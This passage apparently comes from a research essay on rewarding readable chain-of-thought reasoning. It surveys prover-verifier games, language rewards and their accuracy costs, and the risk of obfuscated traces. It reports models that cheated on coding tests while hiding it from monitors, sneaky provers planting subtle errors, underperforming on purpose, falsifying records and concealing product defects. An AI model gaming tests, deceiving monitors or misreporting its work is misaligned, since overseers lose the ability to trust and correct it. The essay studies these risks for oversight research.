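1. The verifier, which in the main experiment has about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget for pretraining, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
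2. The prover's prompt gives it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should convince the verifier of a right solution. In the sneaky role, it should convince the verifier of a wrong one.
3. Training continues until the sneaky role's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful role's right ones. The next round begins with fresh copies of both models, and the new solutions join the verifier's examples.

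Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, measured from the average for that problem and role. Let $c$ be 1 if the solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let $h$ be 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}c\,h\,v & \text{if } v>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A helpful solution that scores 0.5 above average earns 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. A right solution that scores below average earns −1, which is less than the −0.5 for the wrong but moderately convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritised convincing the verifier over being right. Training went worse when they tried the reverse. They suspect the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without looking for the mistake.

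Over the rounds, the sneaky solutions went from nonsense to careful work with small errors. In one late example, two people painting their flat need to cover 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution is careful except that it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons when three would be enough.

To find out whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were right, giving them 45 seconds for each. Excluding four people who did no better than chance, they collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors became slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained only for right answers. On the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, which resembled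 human working, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

The prover trained in the prover-verifier game solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the rates as about 60% and 80%. In their own version, which used smaller models, the gap was wider, with rates of 22.3% and 57.0%.

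The loss of accuracy may come partly from the design of the game, which made the prover find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kim and Lee suggest this as a possible cause, and they avoided almost all of the loss by having a separate translator write the justification. A modern reasoning model could also work in its trace and then write a checkable solution as its final answer. This would probably reduce the loss too, but the trace itself would be no easier for the overseer to read.

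### Why people benefited from training for a small model

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model also suited people. This is probably because a small model and a person with 45 seconds have similar limits. Both know everyday English and school arithmetic and can check a step that is written out, but neither can easily fill in a missing step or work out which of three overlapping attempts the solution relies on.

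The game behaved much the same with verifiers of up to about a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. The exception was a verifier with a ten-thousandth of that budget, which led the prover to pad its solutions with repeated promises to define some useful concepts. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was good but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poor settings caused both failures. But developers often use one frontier model to monitor another, and if the result for large verifiers holds generally, training a model to satisfy such a monitor might do little to make its reasoning readable to humans.

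Readers probably differ least on school mathematics. On graduate science, Roytburg and colleagues' small monitors performed close to chance. A chemist might want a trace to skip the textbook steps and explain the unusual one, while a small model would need the textbook steps as well. The contractors only had to judge whether a solution was right, so their results don't show whether people would notice a remark about hiding something from the user.

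### Starting from readable traces

A developer can also teach the model to write readably before reinforcement learning begins, which doesn't require changing the reward. DeepSeek did this for R1, in addition to using the language reward. It sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1's training began with thousands of these examples.

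DeepSeek had customers in mind as readers. It wanted traces to use "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we", because users found such traces more engaging. It acknowledged that this style might lead users to trust the model too much.

After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples for the next stage of training. It filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Guo and colleagues report scores (in percent) for each stage:

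| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

R1-Zero scored 77.9 on AIME after long reinforcement learning, whereas the model in the next column, which scored 59.0, had only learned from examples, so the drop can't be put down to readability alone. It is fairer to compare R1-Zero with the more readable model after its first reinforcement learning. That model was 4 points behind on AIME, 5 on graduate science and 14 on CNMO, but 13.5 ahead in programming. The final model overtook R1-Zero on AIME and stayed behind on CNMO and graduate science. The models also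 differed in their data and training, so the table doesn't show how much of any gap readability caused.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *AdaMame*, separate the stages more cleanly, though only in small models. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30,000 traces in five languages and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r'=r\,\big(1+2\,m\,\phi\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $m$ is 1 if a language detector finds that the response matches the question's language and 0 if not, and $\phi$ grows from 0.1 to 1 during training. A right answer in the right language earns 1.2 at first and 3 by the end, while a right answer in another language always earns 1. Unlike under DeepSeek's sum, a wrong answer earns nothing for being in the right language.

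| Version | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| After the example traces | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning for right answers only | 66.6% | 67.8% |
| Or with the language factor as well | 67.9% | 70.1% |

Most of the improvement in language came from the examples, and the language factor added a little more without lowering accuracy. But the traces also shrank from an average of about 1,700 tokens to about 160. The language score doesn't measure how many of the reasoning steps a trace includes, so a trace could be in perfect Portuguese and leave out half of them.

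Habits taught before reinforcement learning may not last through it, either. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning erased the newly taught habit of writing "wait". This may be why DeepSeek combined its readable examples with a reward that applied during reinforcement learning.

A filter can only remove what it is built to detect, so one for mixed languages would miss the odd uses of words like "watchers" and "Redwood" in o3's traces. Some researchers have asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter such traces before using them to train later models. One possible answer is that nearly all of o3's traces contained some odd vocabulary, so a strict filter would have left almost nothing to train on. A looser filter would have left odd vocabulary in the training data, and later models would have learned to use it.

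Discarding traces that mix languages may also remove hard problems from the training data more often than easy ones. Li and colleagues found that QwQ wrote longer traces on harder problems and mixed languages more in longer traces, even per token. A developer could compensate by sampling hard problems more often.

### Using a judge's score as a penalty

The most direct approach is a legibility penalty based on a judge's grade. With Emmons and colleagues' score $L$, which runs from 0 to 4, the reward could be

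$$r=c-\lambda\Big(1-\frac{L}{4}\Big)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets the price of being hard to read. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a right answer with a trace that scores 2 earns 0.9.

Kirchner and colleagues mention a version with human judges, but chose a small model partly because it is easier to scale. Human ratings could also reward the wrong thing, since the format that Lim and colleagues' participants read best wasn't the one most of them preferred.

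Three pieces of evidence suggest how a model judge might perform, although none tests a penalty for poor legibility. The closest is a variant of the prover-verifier game in which the prover had no roles and its reward was the verifier's score. Each round ran until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it was mostly convincing the verifier of wrong answers. The verifier then trained on those solutions and generally became harder to fool. But people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions over three rounds. The pilot study had only 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real effect.

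In multilingual training, a model learned to exploit its judge. Ki and colleagues describe M-Thinker, a method that combines a yes-or-no reward for using the right language with a judge's score for how closely the trace follows an English example. M-Thinker's second version solved 66.5% of the problems in the test above, but its language score was 11.8%, compared with 57.5% for the original model. According to *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), the model reasoned largely with English and Chinese patterns, which raised its score from the judge, and added enough words of the target language to pass the language detector.

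DeepSeek expected this kind of problem. It didn't use learned judges to reward its models on reasoning problems, because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It did use learned judges for general requests, where it had no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

A developer could keep retraining the judge, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier. The verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute could be fooled until the fifth round, while one with a hundredth resisted every attack after the first. But they could correct the verifier because they knew which answers were right, and a developer has no equivalent record of which traces are legible. To learn that a judge has given a high grade to an unreadable trace, someone has to test whether real readers can use the trace, for example by having them find errors in it or finish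 the reasoning. A developer with such a test could reward the readers' success directly instead of the judge's opinion. Either reward might also teach the model to hide things from its readers.

### How the costs compare

| Method | Reader it serves | Measured change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward, 7-billion-parameter model | Someone who knows the target language | About none in mathematics, a slight loss in coding |
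| Blocking English, 32-billion-parameter model | A Chinese reader | −5.6 points on one test, a gain on another |
| Starting the trace in the user's language, 32-billion-parameter model | A speaker of that language | From +1.5 points on easy questions to −8.5 on the hardest |
| Readable examples and language reward, R1 against R1-Zero | A user of the product | −9 to +2 points in competition mathematics, −4 in science, +16 in programming |
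| Prover-verifier game | A small model or a hurried person | About −20 points, and −35 in a smaller version |
| Penalty from a legibility judge | Depends on the judge | Unknown |

Training a strong model to keep reasoning in a language it already uses seems to reduce its performance only slightly. Performance has fallen much more when models were trained to reason in a language they hardly know, or to make the only reasoning they write out easy for a weak checker to verify. The programming gain in the table probably comes more from R1's additional training than from its readable traces.

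None of these figures comes from a current frontier model, and how the loss changes with model size is unclear. In Qi and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter models lost about half their accuracy and the 32-billion-parameter models about a third. On graduate science, though, the larger of two models from the same family lost 14 points and the smaller only 3. Sullivan and Koller's theorem doesn't give the size of the loss.

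To measure properly how much a legibility term reduces performance, a developer would have to train two copies of a frontier model from the same starting point, with the same computing budget, and add the term to only one. Even then, a small reduction could have two explanations. Plain English may be good enough for the reasoning the model needs to do, or the model may be doing that reasoning outside the trace, in which case changing the wording would not reduce performance because the text hardly affects the answer.

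## Can rewarding readable reasoning make it a worse guide to the model?

Lower performance isn't the only possible cost of rewarding readable reasoning. The reward could also leave overseers with traces that are easier to read but reveal less. The argument has three steps:

1. If training rewards traces that a reader approves of, the model learns to write what that reader approves of.
2. A trace can win approval without being informative, and an informative trace can lose it.
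3. The model may therefore end up writing approved traces that no longer reflect what it does.

The first step mostly just describes what reinforcement learning does, given enough training. The second depends on what the reader approves of. The third also assumes that the model can do well at its task without writing down the reasoning the reader dislikes. If it can't, it has to give up some of the reward for the task or some of the reward for readable reasoning.

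### What happened when a monitor's verdict became part of the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported seeing all three steps in coding tasks. They first showed how useful unrewarded traces can be. While training a frontier model, they used GPT-4o to look for attempts to pass tests without solving the problem. For two common cheats, GPT-4o caught 95% of cases when it could read the traces and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

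They then trained a less advanced model with a reward that required it to pass the tests and avoid being flagged by a monitor that read its trace. At first, this produced more genuine solutions than in a comparison model and no more cheating. Later in training, the model still cheated at a substantial rate, but its traces described sensible-looking work beforehand, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

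Even at that stage, the model cheated less than the comparison model and solved more problems honestly. A developer relying only on the monitor would have thought the model had nearly stopped cheating. Baker and colleagues knew it was cheating more than that because they had built the tasks so that a separate check could detect the most common cheat.

They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker or more expensive model, to avoid shaping the traces. A legibility tax, by contrast, comes from shaping a model's reasoning for its readers.

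The monitor in the training experiment saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, which made cheating unusually easy to hide. Josh Levy, commenting on the work, argued that if the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both. The cheats were also simple enough for the model to carry out without writing out a plan, and Baker and colleagues expect complicated ones to be harder to hide.

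### Clear wording and innocent content

The monitor in that experiment penalised what the traces said, whereas a legibility penalty is supposed to concern only how they say it. Take the coding model that hard-codes the answers to two tests, and suppose that it could write any of these traces before doing so:

| Trace | Reward for clear wording | Reward for innocent content |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll hard-code the answers to tests 1 and 2." | High | Low |
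| "hc t1 t2" | Low | High, if the monitor can't read it |
| "I'll write a function that handles every case." | High | High |

Rewarding clear wording does not favour the lie in the last row over the confession in the first, but rewarding innocent content does. Rewarding innocent content also favours the shorthand over the confession, so it could make traces less readable as well as less honest.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this distinction. It splits the reward into a part for the output and a part for the trace. The two parts conflict if no trace that scores well can describe the computation needed for a good output. They are orthogonal if some trace can both score well and describe that computation. For example, a reward for writing only in capital letters is orthogonal because a model can still state, in capitals,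 that it is about to cheat. The two parts are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model better at the task, which might happen when the trace is rewarded for sound derivations.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested these categories on two tasks, one that involved planting flaws in code and one that involved tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards but stayed high under the other types. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why training pressure on reasoning traces did not lead to concealment in some earlier experiments.

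Rewarding clear wording may also change a trace's content, even though such a reward looks orthogonal and so should carry less risk than a reward for innocent content. A reward counts as orthogonal if a suitable trace exists, but training may settle on a different one. For example, deleting a foreign sentence satisfies DeepSeek's language reward just as well as translating it. A judge of clarity might also mark down a trace that interrupts a derivation with speculation about hidden tests, because the digression makes it harder to follow. The Frontier Model Forum's default against training traces to "look nice" makes more sense if judges can't separate wording from content.

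Whether a reward for legibility conflicts with the reward for the answer can also depend on the reader. If a chemistry problem needs reasoning that a small checker can't follow in any wording, no trace can satisfy the checker and still describe that reasoning, so the two rewards are in conflict. With a chemist as the reader, they might be orthogonal. Demanding that a frontier model write for the weakest available reader may therefore be riskier than it sounds, and training the reader would reduce the conflict. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty was in conflict with the answer reward for a similar reason. It pushed the model into abbreviations that no longer showed what it was tracking.

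Developers can also keep traces readable by penalising the model for moving away from its starting version, which writes ordinary English. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the AI Security Institute compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning matched what the model did in the run without such a penalty, but not in the run with one. One possible explanation is that the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged honest descriptions of it. The comparison covers only two runs, but the penalty wasn't specific to cheating, and developers routinely use similar ones.

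Training o3 on reasoning traces may even have made its own traces harder to read. The model repeated words such as "disclaim" more often over the course of safety training, when OpenAI fine-tuned it on traces of reasoning about safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who had seen traces from several stages, considered this fine-tuning the most likely cause. His judgement is informed, but it concerns one model and doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the rest of the safety training.

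The same post points out that o3 still did well in OpenAI's monitorability tests. It scored about the same as o4-mini and Kimi K2, and at maximum reasoning effort it scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are far cleaner. If these scores are a fair measure, a messy trace can be more informative to a monitor than a clean one.

### Traces that graders saw by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders (language models that score a model's work) see some models' reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. It found the mistake when it built a system to detect such cases and ran it on past training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

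OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. Graders that could see the traces disagreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts disagreed with each other. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. It then ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, and all but one used more affected samples than any released model had. The trace properties it examined didn't change substantially.

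Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is mostly about content too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only for those. That would be 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake). The graders would still agree almost perfectly, and the monitorability score might not change, but the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal.

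Whether so little pressure is enough depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed signs of such goals. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch a harmful plan that required written reasoning. Overseers would mainly lose an early warning that the model had bad goals.

The reviewer also judged that OpenAI's case wouldn't convince anyone who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence, and outsiders have little other evidence. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, for seemingly avoiding this mistake. Anthropic had exposed reasoning traces to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

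None of this shows that a legibility penalty would be harmless. Only a small share of the traces reached OpenAI's graders, and those traces seem to have had little effect on the scores. A legibility penalty would score traces on purpose, possibly in every episode.

Hiding the traces from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on the traces either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how a reward for safe answers can also affect the trace. Because the model writes its answer after its trace, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both.

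### Should developers ever train against a monitor?

The strictest view is that developers should train only on a model's final output. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that any method for finding out how a model reached its output loses its value once it becomes a training signal, because the model learns to defeat it. Developers then can't tell how the model is reaching its outputs in the cases where they most need to know.

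*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) makes a tentative case for allowing more training against chain-of-thought monitors. It argues that all alignment training already rewards imperfect signs of good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of an answer. The essay quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no principle that permits such training on behaviour but forbids it on a model's internals. He thinks the answer depends on what experiments show.

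Some experiments are encouraging. When Anthropic trained a model to slip flawed code past a single monitor, the model learned to use its reasoning to help it do so. When the model had to get past two monitors, one that read the code and another that also read the reasoning, its reasoning stopped helping. The research group FAR trained models against lie detectors that read a model's internal state. Models trained against a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies lied over 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, or with certain other changes to the training, they lied less than 25% of the time. A developer would still have to know how well the detector catches the lies that matter.

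In the discussion of the essay, Schoen objects that developers need at least one detector that they never train on, because otherwise they can't tell whether training removed the bad behaviour or only the signs of it. He also complains that companies tend to assume a technique is safe for reasoning traces until someone proves otherwise.

In OpenAI's study of metagaming in o3, one test tempted the model to falsify records. The share of traces that contained reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down that it suspects a test. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, the share of traces with such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the rate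 of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The essay also describes a calculation by Matt MacDermott that separates training on a detector from using it to choose between models. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training recipes produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries recipes at random and discards every model that fails, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

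$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%$$

If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and it is easy to fool, nearly all of them pass, but still only about 10% are aligned.

A developer could use legibility scores in the same way, rejecting training recipes that make traces unreadable but never rewarding the traces themselves. This works only if the developer discards the recipes that fail, because adjusting a recipe until its model passes brings back some of the pressure that rewarding traces would create. Baker and colleagues similarly worry that fixing only the flaws in a training environment that a monitor detects could leave the model with the cheats that the monitor misses.

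Both sides agree that evidence held back from training is valuable, but they disagree about how much of it developers can reasonably give up for better behaviour. Penalising illegible reasoning gives up less of this evidence than penalising suspicious content, as long as someone separately checks that the clearer traces still contain what overseers are looking for.

### Rewarding information about the output

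In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues propose a way to reward reasoning traces without using a monitor. The reward favours traces that help predict what the model will do, whether or not anyone would approve of them.

For each question $x$, the model writes $n$ traces, $z_1$ to $z_n$, and each trace $z_i$ leads to an output $o_i$. The reward for that pair is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

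where $\pi$ is the model's own probability for the output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own trace. The second uses the average probability across all the traces for the same question. Without the adjustment for length, the average reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, given the question.

Suppose the output is a single token, "B", and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 after the trace that preceded it and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other traces. The average across all four is 0.3, so the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.3)\approx0.98$. If "B" were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero. A stock plan that appears before both honest and dishonest programs earns nothing, because it doesn't help predict which will follow. A trace that admits to cheating before a dishonest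 program can earn as much as a sound plan before an honest one.

The average reward could rise just because traces that were already informative became more so. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards for each question at their 75th percentile. Traces above that point all earn the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative ones.

The model could also raise its reward by inventing a private code. To discourage this, they limit how far the outputs that follow a given trace can move from those of the original model. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence, which for a single trace is

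$$\chi^2=\sum_{o}\frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}-1$$

where $p(o)$ is the new model's probability for output $o$ and $q(o)$ is the original model's. Take the delivery model from earlier. If "Kestrel" means nothing to the original model, it picks each of the eight routes with probability 1/8 after reading it. A new model that always takes route 6 after "Kestrel" has a divergence of $8-1=7$, far above the limits in the main experiments, which ranged from 0.4 to 1. If it writes "Take route 6" instead, the divergence is close to zero, because the original model would also have obeyed.

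This limit discourages new codes but does not rule them out. If it applies to the average over traces, a code worth 7 in one trace out of ten would add only 0.7. The limit also does not affect codes that the original model already had. If the original model used "watchers" to mean graders, the trained model can keep doing so. The only reader in the formula is the model itself, so the reward encourages informative traces but not traces that anyone else can read. Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a separate problem that still needs work.

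They tried the method on the compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, which had lost monitorability as its traces shrank. With a limit of 1, after 200 steps of compression, the results were:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, 56.3% is about 0.18 points on the four-point scale, since compression had lowered the score by only 0.31. Gains were similar with judges from Anthropic and Google. The weaker result on AIME suggests that the improvement carries over only partly from graduate science, the subject used in training, to competition mathematics. Rewarding traces just for being longer did about as well, so this experiment is weak evidence for the formula itself.

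A coding model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor is a better test. Anwar and colleagues compared several ways of retraining it:

| Version | Cheats | Genuine solutions | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward, no limit on divergence | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
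| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method reduced undetected cheats from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model chose honest plans more often rather than admitting to the same cheats. Without the limit on divergence, undetected cheats fell to about 5%, but the model solved fewer than half as many problems and the monitor raised five times as many false alarms.

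Longer traces explain little of this, since the version rewarded for length wrote traces about as long. Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the trained models were just copying their final answers into their traces. Deleting the copies hardly changed the monitorability results.

In another experiment, training on documents that described a monitor had taught the model to conceal product defects from customers and to disguise its reasoning. The method reduced the model's rate of denying defects from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of deceptive cases the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

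These results weaken the objection's second step, because a trace that looks good but carries no information about the output can't earn this reward. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats in the coding experiment. Nobody has yet shown that the gains last through further training or hold up when a model adapts to evade monitors. The reward, like Anwar and colleagues' earlier analysis of monitoring, leaves out intentions that don't affect the output.

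### How well can models control their traces?

A model might also hide its reasoning deliberately if it can control what it writes in its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability on 13 reasoning models. More than 13,000 tasks paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in the trace that they were failing to comply, but continued anyway.

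Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one OLMo-3 model's score to less than a tenth of what it had been. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

Following a user's odd formatting request is only a rough stand-in for hiding a plan. Low controllability scores also don't protect against the kind of concealment that Baker and colleagues found, because training can favour traces that happen to get past a monitor even if the model can't disguise its reasoning on request. OpenAI warned that direct pressure on traces could reduce monitorability even if controllability stayed low.

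Later findings are less reassuring. In the AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. OpenAI's later work found that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their reasoning, which it did not do in the OLMo-3 run. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what it rewards.

Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in control on GPQA after their training, once they accounted for trace length. Nobody has reported the same check for a legibility penalty. The check is particularly relevant to such a penalty because a model that learns to adjust its traces to suit a reader may be learning the skill it would need to mislead one.

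## How do people learn to read specialised notation and other people's shorthand?

Developers who don't want to risk rewarding a model for readable reasoning could train its readers instead. There is hardly any direct evidence on how well people would learn to read a model's reasoning. Levy and colleagues' participants did little better than chance at identifying which sentence had influenced a model, but they had no practice with feedback. Psychologists have, however, measured how well people learn to read codes, notations and one another's private notes.

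### From dots and dashes to words

Morse code replaces each letter with a pattern of short and long signals. Bryan and Harter (1897), in *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language*, tested student telegraph operators every week for months and plotted how fast they could send and receive Morse. Sending improved quickly and then levelled off. Receiving improved more slowly and stalled for weeks a little below the speed needed for main-line work before it rose again.

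In a follow-up study in 1899, they tested a learner on unrelated letters, unrelated words and ordinary sentences. The learner eventually became faster on sentences than on the other two. According to *Digraph Frequency Effects in Skilled Typing*, they concluded that learners first handle single dots and dashes as units, then letters, and finally words and phrases. They attributed the stall to the time the lower-level habits take to become automatic.

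If people learning Morse code do stall for a time before improving again, a developer who tested trainee readers of AI reasoning during a similar stall might wrongly conclude that they had reached their limit. But the stall may not be real. In *Re*, a mailing-list message, Watson (2002) wrote that statistically the plateaus seem to be "more in the eye of the beholder". Fred Keller, a psychologist who had worked on Morse training, called the stall a "phantom plateau" in 1958.

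The advantage for sentences is more relevant to model traces, because it suggests that much of a good operator's speed comes from knowing the language of the message. Army intercept operators can't rely on this knowledge because the messages they copy are encrypted. *Motor Control in Keyboard Tasks and Research on Morse Code Copy* (Mullins, 1992) describes their training as effective but inefficient, because it took a long time and many trainees dropped out. Mullins didn't compare them with people learning to copy plain English, so encryption may not be the reason for the long training and the dropouts.

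Readers can use most of their knowledge of English to understand a trace written in clipped English. A trace that uses ordinary words in private senses is worse than an encrypted one in this respect, because that knowledge leads readers to the wrong meaning, as with o3's "watchers".

Learners also differ a lot in how much training they need. Long Island CW Club's *Differences in Student Performance* (2024) cites a 1968 US Army manual that says students needed an average of 55 hours to reach 12 words a minute in Morse code. Fast learners needed 18 hours and slow ones up to 110. The best predictor of a student's progress was how quickly they learned the first four or five characters. If the same is true of reading AI reasoning traces, a developer could try out many candidates for an hour or two and train only the quickest.

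How people start may matter as much as how long they practise. Pierpont (2002), in *The Art and Skill of Radio-Telegraphy*, a manual for radio amateurs, reports that most people who memorise Morse code from a printed table get stuck at about ten words a minute. They have to translate each sound into dots and dashes and then recall the matching letter. Pierpont advises learners to throw the table away and learn each letter as a sound. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experiment, but it suggests that a glossary of a model's odd words wouldn't be enough to make someone a fluent reader. A glossary also helps only if the reader thinks to look a word up, which is unlikely with a familiar word like "watchers".

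Some codes are too large to memorise. Language Log's *Chinese Telegraph Code (CTC)* describes a code that gave Chinese characters four-digit numbers from 0000 to 9999. Some operators memorised hundreds of them, and a few exceptional ones a thousand or so, but they had to look up the rest, which was fairly easy at the receiving end. Commercial codes replaced whole sentences. In one code book from 1920, "ENBET" meant that the captain was insane. These systems worked because sender and receiver had the same book. Nobody writes such a book for a model's private vocabulary, so its readers would have to compile one from examples.

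### What experts see that beginners don't

Chess gives the best-known evidence that expert reading depends on familiar patterns. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On their first attempt at middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

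Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random, and all three players did about as badly as the beginner had on real positions. They concluded that the master had done better on real positions because he remembered groups of pieces that often occur together, such as a castled king with its pawns, and not because he had a better memory in general. A beginner had to remember each piece separately.

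The experiment had only three players, so it could easily have missed a small difference. Gobet and Simon (1996) later combined the results of many such experiments and found that stronger players remember random positions slightly better, perhaps because even a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance. But their advantage is much smaller than it is with real positions.

A person who had read thousands of one model's traces would probably gain a similar advantage, and lose much of it when the patterns changed. The patterns could change when the developer releases a new version, or within a single version when the model behaves unusually. Overseers are often looking for that unusual behaviour, so testing trained readers only on typical traces would overstate how useful these readers are.

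Readers also have to learn which features of a text matter. In *Why Looking Isn't Always Seeing*, Petre (1995) studied graphical programming languages, in which programmers connect boxes with lines instead of writing commands. In experiments Petre had run with Thomas Green, even experienced users took longer to answer questions about graphical programs than about equivalent text. Many people had expected the graphical programs to be easy to read because anyone can look at a picture.

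Petre argues that reading program diagrams takes what she calls readership skills. Experts put related boxes close together, line up parts that do similar work and leave space between parts that don't belong together. She calls these layout choices, which don't affect how the program runs, secondary notation. Expert readers use them to find their way around the diagram. Novices often don't know which features of the layout are meaningful, and may see a connection between two boxes that are next to each other by accident.

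Readers can learn to use signals that nobody designed for them. Early telegraphs drew a wiggly line on a paper tape for the operator to read. As Pierpont describes, operators soon found they could understand the messages from the noise of the machine, and sounders gradually replaced the recorders. An experienced reader of traces might similarly notice that a model writes shorter sentences, or stops correcting itself, when it is about to cheat. But developers should rely on such signs cautiously, because further training can change them without changing the behaviour, much as reinforcement learning changed the way OLMo-3 wrote "wait".

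Mathematical proofs resemble compressed traces more closely, because their authors leave out steps they expect the reader to supply. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged whether short arguments were valid. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason one line followed from the other.

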